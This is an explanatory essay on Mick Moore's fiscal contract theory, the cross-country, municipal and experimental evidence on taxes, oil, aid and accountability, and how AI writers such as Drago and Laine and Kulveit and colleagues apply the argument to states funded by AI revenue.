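# Mick Moore's fiscal contract theory and states funded by AI

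## What Moore argued about taxes and accountable government

The fiscal contract proposition is that governments which depend on taxing their own people tend to become accountable to them, while governments with other income tend not to. The idea appears in the English Parliament's quarrels with the Stuart kings in the seventeenth century, and later in the American colonists' refusal to pay taxes that no legislature of theirs had approved. Scholars of development revived it in the late twentieth century to explain why so many states that depend on oil or foreign aid serve their citizens badly. Some writers on artificial intelligence have lately extended it to states that might one day depend on income from AI.

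The source of a government's money matters because of what the government has to do to get it. A dollar of oil royalties pays for as much teaching as a dollar of income tax, but a handful of officials can collect the royalties. To collect income tax, a government has to find people, work out what they earn and get them to hand over some of it. Those people can hide their money, resist, move away or ask for something in return.

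The proposition owes its name to Mick Moore, a political economist at the Institute of Development Studies in Sussex. In *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries* (2004), Moore asked whether the governments of poor countries would improve if they depended more on their own taxpayers. He started from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that the great change in modern European history was the shift from rulers who lived off their own estates to rulers who lived off regular taxes on private incomes, rather than the rise of capitalism or bureaucracy. Moore thought Schumpeter had offered a perspective but not a theory. For the causal steps he relied mainly on Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital and European States* (1992) traced how rulers who bargained with the owners of capital ended up with stronger states. Moore worded his own claim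 modestly, writing that "very crudely", and relative to other types of state, tax states "will tend toward accountable, representative government".

### Earned and unearned income

In Moore's terms, a tax state relies mainly on regular taxes on private incomes and businesses. A rentier state relies largely on unearned income, which it obtains with little organisational or political effort, especially among its own population.

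Moore's definition of "earned" state income changed over time. Moore (1998), in *Death Without Taxes*, placed state incomes on a continuum according to how much bureaucratic work went into collecting them and whether citizens got real services in return. Moore (2001), in *Political Underdevelopment*, kept organisational effort as a criterion and added political effort, meaning the money, competent staff and attention that a state invests in protecting and raising its citizens' capacity to pay. By that test, a state with separate, working services to collect income, property, customs and turnover taxes earns its income, while one that gets a yearly cash grant from an oil-rich neighbour and raises the rest through a flat import duty hardly does. Moore (2007), in *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance?*, narrowed the test to organisational effort alone and used it to rate eight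 sources of revenue.

| Source of revenue | Effort it takes | Importance in the later twentieth century |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of permissions, titles and public offices | Low | Rare |
| Issuing currency | Low | Significant in some cases, then fading |
| State monopolies on goods such as salt or tobacco | Medium | Rare |
| State property and state-owned industry | Medium to high | Important in centrally planned economies |
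| State monopolies on crop exports | Medium | Common in poor countries at mid-century, then largely gone |
| Oil, gas and mineral exports | Low | Very important for a limited number of states |
| Grants from other states and international bodies | Low | Important for many poor countries |
| Broad taxes on people and businesses | High | Widespread, and dominant in wealthier countries |

State property scores fairly high, presumably because a government funded by its railways has to run them. The sources in the middle of the scale have mostly dwindled, so states now rely on some mixture of broad taxes, which take a lot of work, and resource exports or aid, which take little.

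Most unearned income is rent, which is income well above the cost of producing something and goes to whoever controls a scarce thing. Moore divided rents into natural resource rents and strategic rents. Natural resource rents come chiefly from oil. Lifting a barrel from under a desert may cost a couple of dollars, and because oil is extracted in few places, the surplus goes to large companies and central governments. *Taxation and the Political Agenda, North and South* (Moore 2004) gave an early estimate that rents from energy, minerals and forests averaged about 20 per cent of national output in Middle Eastern countries between 1990 and 2001. Politicians could have taken that much without giving producers a reason to stop producing in the short term. Strategic rents go to governments whose territory, alliance or vote other states value. They include payments for military bases and control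 of canals, but most of the money is development aid, which by Moore's account typically supplied half or more of government resources in most poor countries.

Rentier states of this kind are new. Sixteenth-century Spain relied for a time on American gold, but almost no country that is now rich went through a rentier phase as it developed. Such incomes are possible only when buyers are many times richer than sellers and transport between them is cheap.

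### The European bargain

Moore's account of how taxes produced representation begins with war. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, a European ruler who could not pay for soldiers and ships risked losing the whole country to a neighbour who could. The simplest way to raise the money was to take it by force. This worked badly in farming societies because people resisted and collectors who used force could easily keep much of the money.

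Moore argued that rulers raised more revenue when taxpayers had agreed to the taxes. When a king and the representatives of the main taxpayers settled together what the taxes would be and what they would fund, collection became cheaper and revenue more predictable, so the king could plan and merchants could invest without fear of a sudden levy. The two sides also had a reason to look for policies that benefited both. Moore's example is a promise to strengthen the Royal Navy and push Dutch merchants out of North America, which, if kept, would bring English merchants more trade and the crown more customs revenue. Taxpayers who had helped decide on a war were more willing to pay for it when it went badly, and an assembly of taxpayers had a strong reason to watch how officials spent their money. The king also had a stake in his taxpayers' prosperity.

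These gains came to rulers slowly, though, while sharing power was dangerous immediately. Moore, following Tilly, argued that mobile capital pushed rulers to share power anyway. A London merchant who sold Flemish cloth in the Levant could move to Amsterdam or Antwerp if the king of England treated him badly. A peasant could not move his field, so where revenue came from farming, rulers mostly kept taxing by coercion, through landlords or through tax farmers, private contractors who collected taxes for the ruler. Paying taxes therefore does not give people influence unless the ruler needs their money and they could withhold it or move it elsewhere.

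In England, Parliament authorised a quarter of the crown's revenue between 1560 and 1640 and 97 per cent of it between 1689 and 1714, according to figures Moore cites from the historian Michael Braddick. In *Taxation and state-building in developing countries*, which she edited with Moore and Odd-Helge Fjeldstad, Bräutigam describes how the bureaucracy changed too. In the late seventeenth century the British state gave up tax farming and set up permanent revenue offices with salaried staff, promotion on merit and pensions. Excise officers had to know algebra and calculus. The government began to collect trade statistics in 1696, and lenders who could see a reliable stream of taxes accepted lower interest on its bonds.

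Rulers struck this bargain with wealthy merchants and other large taxpayers, not with the population at large, and it produced a state accountable to the propertied elite. In eighteenth-century Britain, the large taxpayers, the members of Parliament and the government's lenders were largely the same people. Moore reports that some historians think this overlap explains why even a large public debt strengthened Parliament. The model does not explain how people without property later gained the vote.

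Moore addressed the modern form of this worry, that a government which depends on taxpayers will answer to them and neglect everyone too poor to pay. In the 2007 paper he judged it misplaced for countries with fragile institutions. He reasoned that a government that has to persuade any group to pay taxes accepts some restraint on its power, protects people and property, and comes to want economic growth, all of which normally benefit the poor. His argument is about what is likely, and it depends on the merchants or companies wanting general rules more than private favours. He later gave reasons to doubt that they do.

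Moore also noted that the English case was special. Merchants who vote money to arm a king have to worry that he will turn the arms on them and take the next payment by force. But Britain's strength was mainly at sea, and a fleet is poorly suited to repressing people on land. The fleet also protected the merchants' trade, so they got more for their money than they would have from an army. And a parliament that included long-distance traders already existed, where the two sides could make the deal. Moore judged that theories drawn from this history score better on "inherent appeal and plausibility" than on rigorous testing. The separate literature on oil states persuaded him to take them further.

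### What oil money removes

Moore listed seven "political pathologies" that dependence on oil tends to produce, compared with dependence on a broad tax base. He presented them together, but they have different causes.

Moore argued that several problems follow when a state does not have to tax its citizens. The best known is that rulers become independent of citizens. Their income arrives whatever people think, so it is cheaper to buy off those likely to cause trouble and pay for an army and an intelligence service to deal with the rest. Civic politics also weakens. People who pay no direct taxes have less sense that the government is spending their money. Without arguments over who pays how much, politics has more space for quarrels about morality and values, where compromise is much harder. The state becomes vulnerable to armed rivals, because regular tax collection helps keep officials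 present and working in the countryside, and where they withdraw, guerrillas can raise the taxes instead. The quality of the civil service also stays poor. A few specialists, whom rulers may hire from abroad, can collect the revenue from an oilfield, so posts elsewhere go to clients and supporters while able young people head for the army and the intelligence agencies.

Other effects on the list come from the nature of oil. Foreign powers intervene because they worry about their oil supply, and their backing keeps regimes with little support at home in office. Coups are tempting because whoever seizes the central government gets nearly all the money, so rulers spend heavily to prevent them and share power with nobody. Budgets stay hidden because the revenue comes from a few companies whose dealings with the government are easy to conceal. Moore described Pertamina, Indonesia's state oil company,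 as a state within a state under Suharto.

Moore returned to these different causes in 2007. He suspected that scholars had underestimated the role of greed and threat. A government with great mineral wealth assumes that many people would like to replace it, probably by force, so it arms itself. That alone could produce a militarised and closed regime, whether or not the citizens paid taxes. He thought that all these processes might operate at once, and that it was very difficult to distinguish them rigorously.

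Moore did not regard the list as a finished theory. It did not account for the size of the rents, though a Gulf monarchy that could give nearly all its citizens a comfortable life plainly differs from an ordinary oil state. It also had at least one well-known exception, Botswana. On balance, the case studies and cross-country statistics then available convinced him that rentier state theory was broadly right about oil. He was much less sure about aid. Strategic rents are hard to measure and take many forms, and donors may send more money to some countries because they are badly governed, in which case the aid would not be the cause of the bad government.

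### Conditions and second thoughts

If oil money does harm by freeing rulers from taxpayers, more taxation might do good. The practical question behind Moore's 2004 article was whether poor countries that taxed themselves more would get a "governance dividend", in which the government gave organised citizens more say over revenue and spending, and they paid higher taxes more willingly in exchange. Moore wrote that he was "unable to provide anything like an answer".

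Because nobody can rerun European history, Moore imagined an experiment in which a benign world power stripped sub-Saharan Africa of its rents and then let its states fight and absorb one another, so that those that had bargained with their taxpayers would win. He was fairly confident that the experiment would fail, because war had built states in Europe only in combination with many other circumstances that no longer hold. Poor countries today took shape under or beside states that were already rich. Modern weapons have made ordinary citizens weaker relative to their rulers, and rulers can keep their money in foreign banks.

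Moore gave a list of conditions, rather than an answer, for when taxation leads to accountable government. The government has to find negotiation more attractive than force, which is more likely when a national government deals with well-off city dwellers than when local officials deal with farmers. It must also lack easier sources of money. Cheap loans from international institutions let it avoid dealing with its taxpayers, and the resulting debts may allow the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to bypass the legislature and dictate taxes.

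Above all, taxpayers have to act together. Each would do better with a private favour from the government than with a share in a common bargain, and Moore found it remarkable that European merchants had held together so long, though he did not claim to know why. In most developing countries, he pointed out, the largest taxpayers are companies. Their owners, often foreigners or members of small ethnic minorities, take little direct part in politics and may use their influence only for narrow ends. The government's lenders are overseas banks with no particular link to the taxpayers. Officials often have wide discretion over who owes what, which makes it rational for each firm to plead its own case and easy for the state to divide taxpayers.

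Some developments could still help taxpayers hold governments to account. Nearly every country now has a legislature with at least formal power over taxes, and lower inflation makes it easier to track public money from year to year. Most developing countries have adopted value-added tax, which makes small traders very aware of paying because they have to keep records. Its introduction in Ghana in 1995 set off riots in which several people died. Moore expected that once such a tax was established, it might give small taxpayers an issue to organise around.

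The case Moore found most encouraging was political scientist Gerald Easter's comparison of Poland and Russia after communism. The Russian government tried to bargain with those who controlled a few very large enterprises, got little reliable revenue from them and went back to coercion. The Polish government took the harder course and taxed wages directly. It met more resistance at first, but within about a decade it had steadier revenue and a social pact with organised labour. Both governments depended on domestic revenue, and the one that had to deal with a great many payers ended up with better politics, though two countries that differed in so many other ways cannot prove much.

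By 2007 Moore was writing much more about how taxation itself can damage government. Tax collectors in many poor countries practise what he called coercive taxation, which taxpayers have good reason to see as arbitrary, unfair or brutal. In the worst cases, local officials in rural China would descend on a group of houses, demand payment of any of dozens of levies, and beat those who could not or would not pay. In milder cases, revenue officers return to a brewery that has already paid, say they are behind on their targets, and hint that an inspector could always find some breach of the regulations.

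Moore gave several causes of coercive taxation. Most citizens have few ways to restrain officials who have the power to demand money. A poor farming economy leaves few written records and makes little use of banks, so the same official assesses a household's tax and collects it in cash. Farmers cannot move their land, and local governments with little else to tax pursue them for small sums. Pressure from the IMF to meet yearly revenue targets may make matters worse, though Moore thought this hard to establish. Much of this fits the European model, in which officials bargain with taxpayers who can leave. Peasants cannot leave, so officials can coerce them even in a state that depends wholly on taxes.

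In *Tax and the Governance Dividend*, Moore (2015) described his early attachment to taxation as an infatuation. He counted the 2004 article among the most strident versions of his case, although it had declined to answer its own question. He still believed in a governance dividend, but now expected it to be smaller, less reliable and slower to arrive. He changed his view because he had come to see that the theory left out what governments can do to protect themselves from organised taxpayers. New evidence had not forced the change, and he thought the evidence was broadly supportive.

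A government that needs people to pay taxes may offer them a share in power, but it may also offer roads, schools or secure property rights, and give different groups different benefits according to how much revenue each supplies. Providing such benefits gives taxpayers something for their money without requiring rulers to concede any control. Moore took this idea from Jeffrey Timmons, whose reasoning he found plausible but whose statistical support he considered weak.

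Governments can also exempt chosen taxpayers. In six African countries for which the OECD had assembled data, tax exemptions averaged 33 per cent of the taxes collected. Governments usually defend exemptions as a way to attract investors who might otherwise go to a neighbouring country. Moore accepted that this was part of the explanation, but argued that if it were the main reason, governments would grant exemptions openly and by rule. In practice, politicians often grant them case by case and in secret. Exemptions bring politicians money from the firms that benefit, and they keep businesses from organising together. A colleague's field research in Vietnam found that large companies pursued their own tax breaks and stayed out of the business associations, which left the associations too weak to bargain for anyone. Owners of mobile capital, who had pushed European kings towards parliaments,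 get their concessions privately under this system.

Moore thought that he and others had overlooked all this because the early modern setting was much simpler. Except in intense wars, governments then raised only a few per cent of national income, whereas the norm today is 15 to 35 per cent. Few people handed money to a collector, so those who did could more easily act together. Urgent demands for tax came in military emergencies, when survival might seem worth a concession to taxpayers. Kings had no large public spending programmes with which to win over one group at a time, and their hold on their main revenues was too insecure for them to grant exemptions on a large scale.

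## What the evidence shows about taxes, oil, aid and accountability

By 2015, Moore considered the evidence broadly supportive of the fiscal contract proposition. That evidence bears on two claims. The first is that unearned income changes how governments behave, which researchers test by comparing countries, or towns within one country. The second is that paying taxes makes citizens demand more, which they test mostly with field trials and games played for small sums of money. Either claim could be true without the other. A ruler may look after taxpayers because their prosperity increases tax revenue, even if nobody has demanded anything, or may ignore people who demand a great deal.

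### Oil and democracy

Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the claim about governments in 2004 using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services the government provided, but not when taxes rose relative to people's incomes. If he was right, people object more to getting too little for their taxes than to high taxes themselves, so a government that taxes heavily but provides a lot faces less pressure to become more democratic.

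Comparisons of this kind can show that tax states have better governments without showing why. Good governments may be better at getting people to pay, a possibility that a review of studies from 2010 to 2016 for the Transparency and Accountability Initiative left open. Studies of oil face a similar problem. A badly run country attracts few other industries, so oil makes up much of its economy even if it has little oil. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring oil production per person, but countries still differ in other ways. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, were monarchies before anyone drilled for oil there.

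In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to remove such differences by comparing each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its location or colonial past. They found no resource curse. Most of the 53 resource-reliant states whose histories they followed had become more democratic over time, and they judged that resources had helped or had no effect on all but eight.

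Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the late 1970s but wrong about the period since. No country produced oil between 1800 and 1860, and only four produced at least $100 worth per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the oil rent. Producing countries then renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the companies' assets, and the rent went to their governments instead. This shift peaked between 1973 and 1976.

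Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross also objected to the 53 histories because a researcher who looks only at countries with oil cannot tell how democratic they would have been without it. Most oil states had become more democratic, but countries without oil had democratized further.

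The date of the change fits rentier state theory, which is about the money governments receive rather than the oil in the ground. But the timing is not a clean test of the theory, because the price of oil rose steeply in the same decade and governments received a larger share of a much larger sum. The dispute also concerned only whether authoritarian countries become democratic, so it has little bearing on whether oil harms an existing democracy.

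Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, came closer to Moore's own claim by looking at where governments got their money. They thought poor revenue data had prolonged the dispute, since many researchers had used resource income as a proxy for resource revenue. With a much better dataset, they found a large anti-democratic effect, which came mainly from changes in the make-up of government revenue. Oil did more harm than minerals, which they attributed to governments being better at turning oil into revenue. The effect was long-term, so a few years of high oil prices did not quickly change a country's politics.

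This is the strongest cross-country support for the proposition, but it does not answer Moore's question of how much of the harm comes from rulers not depending on taxpayers and how much comes from their fear of rivals.

### Towns with different kinds of money

Towns in one country share a constitution, a legal system and much of their history, so comparing them removes many of the differences that can distort comparisons between states. Gadenne (2017), in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, studied a programme that helped Brazilian municipalities collect their own taxes. Municipalities joined at different times, so she could compare those that had joined with those that had not yet joined. Local tax revenue rose, and municipalities spent the extra money on more and better school facilities. She found no improvement in any measure of local infrastructure when municipalities received larger grants,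 which they were equally free to spend. Her conclusion depends on the assumption that towns did not join just as they were improving for other reasons.

Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, found a similar pattern in Colombia. When the authorities updated the land register, property tax revenue rose for reasons unrelated to how well the town was run. That revenue improved local public services more than oil royalties did. Martínez suggested that voters may know little about money they did not pay themselves, or may not care what happens to it.

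More recent work in Colombia has examined an earlier step in the argument, whether a windfall makes a government tax less. A 2012 reform redistributed royalties among the country's municipalities. Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón (2025), in *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, found that municipalities that lost royalties worked harder at collecting taxes, but not enough to make up the loss. Those that gained royalties collected so much less tax that their total income did not change. In effect, they passed the windfall on to their taxpayers, who might reasonably welcome it. Whether this also weakened residents' influence over their local government is a separate question.

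All these municipalities already had elections, and their mayors could lose office. The studies therefore show that where money comes from affects how an elected local government spends it, but they cannot show that taxes make a government hold elections.

### Norway, Botswana and institutions that came first

Many scholars conclude from cases such as Norway and Botswana that natural resources do political damage only where institutions were already weak. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when oil companies made their first big find in its part of the North Sea in 1969, and it remains one. Botswana had been independent for about a year when prospectors found diamonds there in 1967. It has held regular elections ever since, though the same party won all of them until 2024.

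Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested this idea on 12 countries using the synthetic control method. They compared each country with a combination of several countries that had no oil shock, weighted to resemble it before its oil arrived. The later difference in democracy is the estimated effect of the oil. This effect was negative in the long run in most of the 12, but countries that had been highly democratic beforehand were not harmed.

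Twelve countries is a small sample. Prichard and his colleagues studied far more, however, and found that resource wealth works against democracy in democracies as well as in autocracies. The two findings are compatible if only the most firmly established democracies avoid this effect, since many of the countries that count as democracies in a large dataset are fragile.

It is also unclear what protected Norway. Its government went on taxing people heavily after the oil came, and it saves most of the oil money in a fund that invests abroad. In Moore's terms, Norway never became a rentier state, so it is not evidence that a democracy would survive if it stopped needing its taxpayers. Strong institutions may protect a country partly by preserving its tax system. Using data on 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015, Masi and co-authors argue that resource rents can weaken a government's incentive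 to invest in tax collection, depending on whether political institutions limit what the executive can do with the money. Botswana is a harder case for Moore because its government did come to rely on diamonds, but it is only one small country.

### Whether taxpayers demand more

The most direct evidence about citizens comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began a campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents, most of whom had never been registered or asked to pay a formal tax. For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) worked with the government to randomise when the campaign reached each of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, which contained more than 27,000 properties. In some neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on a wall of each house, asked for the tax and gave a printed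 receipt to anyone who paid. Elsewhere, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and almost none did.

Under the old system 0.1 per cent of owners paid, compared with 11.6 per cent where the collectors had called. Weigel then measured whether residents attended a town hall meeting with officials or took an anonymous evaluation of the government to a drop box in the city centre. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to do so, an increase of 31 per cent. These measurements came about eight months after the tax collection on average, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

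People on the tax register were more likely to take part, but within the taxed neighbourhoods, those who had paid were no more active than those who had not. Weigel thinks this fits bargaining best, because people who are registered but have not yet paid can still withhold their money. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?" Bargaining cannot be the whole explanation, because some people who had already paid also took part. The campaign also raised residents' opinion of what the provincial government could do, which may have made taking part seem more worthwhile.

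Lucy Martin, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina, proposed an explanation that does not need bargaining. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, starts from the finding that most people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. In her model a person earns y, pays tax at rate t and receives public services worth G, and judges the outcome against income before tax. The person's position is therefore

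x = y(1 − t) + G − y = G − ty.

Suppose a government has 20 to spend on each person and its officials steal 5. If the 20 came from oil, people pay no tax, and each is 15 better off instead of 20. If it came from taxes, each person is 5 worse off instead of breaking even. The same amount is missing in both cases, but it hurts more in the second because it is a loss. Martin assumes that people get satisfaction from punishing a leader in proportion to how much the theft hurt them, and that they act when this satisfaction outweighs the drawbacks of acting. If so, taxed citizens would punish leaders for thefts that untaxed citizens would tolerate.

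She tested the model in Kampala, Uganda's capital, in 2012 and 2013, using two games described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*. In one, a player acting as a citizen received a wage of 1,000 shillings and lost half of it in tax. The tax was doubled to give a player acting as a leader a fund of 1,000 shillings. In the other, the citizen received 500 shillings and the leader's fund came from a grant. Either way, the citizen had 500 shillings and the leader had 1,000 to divide. The citizen could then pay 100 shillings to fine the leader 400, but had nothing to gain from doing so because the pair played only once.

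In Martin's experiment in Uganda, the smallest share of the fund that citizens would accept without punishing the leader was about 12 per cent higher when the money came from their tax. It was 30 per cent higher among adult men who earned wages, the group with the most experience of paying tax. The effect seems to come from citizens losing their own money rather than from a stricter general standard of fairness for tax money. When Martin let onlookers who had paid nothing decide on the fine, they were no harsher if they had watched someone else pay tax.

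Loss aversion does not require that taxpayers be able to refuse to pay, so it could affect even the peasants whom Moore thought rulers would simply coerce. Martin's example is Uganda's graduated tax, which the state enforced with jail and abolished in 2006. Local observers commonly believe that people became less involved in politics after that.

An experiment from the Chr. Michelsen Institute, a research centre in Norway, tested two features of tax money that might lead people to demand accountability. Taxpayers have earned the money, and they have held it before the government takes it. *Accountability and taxation* (2023) varied these features separately and reports a higher demand for accountability when both were present. If this holds outside the laboratory, it helps explain why people might watch oil revenue less closely, since most citizens have neither earned nor held it.

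However, a 2019 study by Brandon de la Cuesta and co-authors found that oil and aid money in Ghana and Uganda prompted demands for accountability as strong as those prompted by taxes. Martin's games also took place in Uganda, so a difference between countries cannot explain the disagreement. People may already regard their country's oil, and aid meant for them, as their own, in which case a tax adds little to their sense of ownership. Earlier research was also mixed. The review for the Transparency and Accountability Initiative found only six studies with data on individual citizens. Three of the four that compared countries found no relationship between taxation and what citizens demanded, while both single-country studies, including Martin's, found one.

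The result from Ghana and Uganda weakens the claim about citizens but not the claim about governments. Oil may reduce accountability by letting rulers ignore citizens' demands, however strong they are.

### Taxes that people do not notice

Both loss and ownership depend on people knowing that they have paid. Most tax revenue worldwide now comes from indirect taxes, which customers pay as part of the price and sellers pass on to the government. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues ran further games in Uganda, reported in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, to test whether indirect taxes have the same effect as direct ones. When players could see both kinds of tax equally clearly, both made them more willing to pay to punish a leader. When the experimenters made the indirect tax harder to see, its effect fell by half, and players felt less loss and less ownership of the budget.

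De la Cuesta and colleagues argue that, outside the laboratory, people notice a sales tax when it is new and then get used to the higher prices. This fits the riots in Ghana, which came when value-added tax was new. Moore hoped the tax would help small taxpayers to organise, but he had traders in mind. His hope is less likely to apply to their customers, who get used to the prices and keep no records of what they pay.

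An earlier draft from 2020 compared 195 countries between 1980 and 2018, using corruption to measure accountability. Countries that raised more in direct taxes had less corruption, while indirect taxes made little difference. As is usual with such comparisons, the causation may run the other way, because honest governments may find income tax easier to collect. Still, a state can get almost all its revenue from taxes that its citizens barely notice paying.

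### What governments do with the demands

None of the experiments on citizens shows a government becoming more accountable. In Kananga, for example, Weigel measured who came to the meetings and what they asked for. The government judged the campaign a success and kept collecting the tax door to door.

A government that faces angrier taxpayers can tax them less instead of serving them better. Uganda dropped its graduated tax only after the opposition had made it a rallying point, and it has cut other taxes before elections. Martin interprets this as a government giving up revenue to face fewer demands, which is easier if aid or oil replaces the lost revenue. A government can also move to taxes that people do not notice, and de la Cuesta and co-authors suspect that some governments do so on purpose. In both cases taxpayers have influenced policy, but the government is less accountable to them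 than before.

van den Boogaard, Prichard and colleagues, who studied efforts to engage taxpayers in Ghana and Sierra Leone, warn that without the right conditions taxation may amount to "little more than enforced extraction". Publishing budget figures did not help much unless the figures concerned things taxpayers cared about and led to a discussion with officials. The efforts worked best where the government had visibly acted on complaints, even small ones.

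A government also needs a reason to respond to taxpayers, and in Moore's model that reason is revenue, because taxpayers who have a say pay more willingly. The International Growth Centre's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* reports a test of this idea in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, during a reform that tripled the city's property tax revenue in its first year. Researchers invited 1,809 property owners to discuss local problems with politicians in WhatsApp groups and vote on projects worth about $1,500 each, which the city then carried out. A comparison group got the same projects without the discussion or the vote. Owners who took part trusted the city's politicians more and felt that the government listened to them, whichever party they supported, but overall they were no more likely to pay their property tax. Payment rose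 by 7.4 percentage points among supporters of the mayor's party and fell by about 4 points among its opponents, apparently because the discussions had made it clearer which parties supported the tax reform and which opposed it.

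## How writers on AI use the argument

Moore and the researchers who tested his ideas studied governments funded by taxes, oil or aid. Some writers on AI expect rich countries to develop the problems of oil states, because AI could take over most of the work that people now pay tax on.

Economists take the first step of this argument seriously. Taxes on employment made up just over 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that machines able to do nearly all valuable work could gradually erode both of the main tax bases of modern states, income from labour and people's consumption. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, who propose a tax on the use of AI, reproduce their formula for the most that a government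 can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings respond to taxes. If ε is 0.5, the limit falls from about 46 per cent of output when capital's share is 40 per cent to less than 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

However, a state that loses its income tax revenue does not have to depend on AI companies for money. Korinek and Lockwood find that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue in the first stage of this change. The government would still be taxing people, though a shrinking share of their spending would come from wages.

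### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff and then to lay off people higher up, as AI becomes able to do the work at each level more cheaply. They think income will then go to the owners of AI, data centres, land and energy, and governments will raise less tax from wages and more from companies that make or use AI.

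Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can affect whether they stay in power, by voting or by threatening revolt. A state that taxes wages recovers some of the cost of a school when the pupils grow up and earn more. If AI does the work, the state recovers nothing, so it has no financial reason to pay for a human teacher, though parents may still want one. People without wages also find it harder to press their demands, and a government that taxed AI companies to support them might fall behind countries that did not.

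Drago and Laine's argument differs somewhat from Moore's. In Moore's, taxpayers gain influence because the ruler needs money that they could withhold. Drago and Laine focus mainly on the return a government gets from investing in people, which could disappear even where taxpayers had never bargained with the government. They are also at least as concerned with living standards as with accountability, and a government can provide either without the other.

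Writers on AI expect AI revenue to reduce a state's need to bargain with its citizens more than oil revenue does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, but AI and robots could replace them there too. These writers also expect AI to keep improving. Oil's owners have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out, and AI gives its owners no such reason.

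Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time. They argue that incentives win in the long run because states compete, and those with less effective arrangements lose. One of their examples, from the 2024 article *Anarchy as Architect*, is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have weapons made of it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and as mass infantry replaced the chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. The example supports their general point, but it is about military power rather than taxation.

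In "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe two ways countries have escaped the resource curse. Some, like Norway, had institutions strong enough to control the money. Others kept their economies dependent on the work of many people. Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone would be enough against AI, because the intelligence curse also weakens institutions' incentive to serve people. They therefore want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Later, each person might have an AI agent that earned income by drawing on its owner's judgement and local knowledge. The state would tax that person's income and so depend again on many taxpayers.

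Drago and Laine admit that making workers more productive helps only for a time. The plan for personal agents has a similar weakness. If the agents eventually do as well without their owners' judgement, the owners keep their income only because the law entitles them to it, so they again depend on institutions.

Drago and Laine regard the curse as the default outcome if nobody acts, but not as inevitable. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho presents it as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very harmful.

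### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give taxation a smaller part in a wider argument. They argue that states serve people partly because people vote and partly because states cannot run without them. They suspect that the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state that could do without its population. *Gradual Disempowerment* examines three ties between citizens and the state that AI could weaken.

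If AI produces much of a country's output, it also supplies much of the tax revenue, so the government has less need to support people's skills and productivity.

A government also depends on the police, the army and the intelligence services. It cannot treat their members too badly, or harm the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can refuse an order. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

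A state funded by AI would still depend on people in its legal system to write laws, interpret them and decide how strictly to apply them. If AI took over much of this work, the law might become so complex that citizens could not use it without AI.

Governments could come to need their citizens less without anyone planning it. They would adopt AI to keep up with rival states, cut administrative costs and have administrators who do not take bribes. For a time, people might see less crime and better public services. But a government that relies less on its citizens has less to lose by taking away their rights.

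Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and distributing the money might make up for lost wages but could weaken citizens further. A worker who pays income tax gives the government something it needs. If she loses her job and lives on a monthly payment from the state, she depends on the government for her income, and it has less reason to serve her because it no longer needs her taxes. It also gains economic power over her, which it could use if she joined a protest.

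The point applies to Drago and Laine's proposal for a public fund that would own shares in highly automated companies and pay part of the proceeds to citizens. It also applies to the progressive taxes on AI revenue that Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest, though they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The danger presumably depends on how much discretion officials have. A payment that the constitution guarantees equally to everyone is harder to use as a threat than one that officials grant case by case, as they do many of the tax exemptions Moore described. Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs, but that again relies on courts that a government cannot ignore.

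### Whom these writers cite

Neither work cites Moore. Drago and Laine base their claim that resource-rich states have no reason to develop a taxable population on two works from 1997: political scientist Terry Lynn Karl's book on oil states, *The Paradox of Plenty*, and sociologist Miguel Centeno's article on war and taxation in nineteenth-century Latin America.

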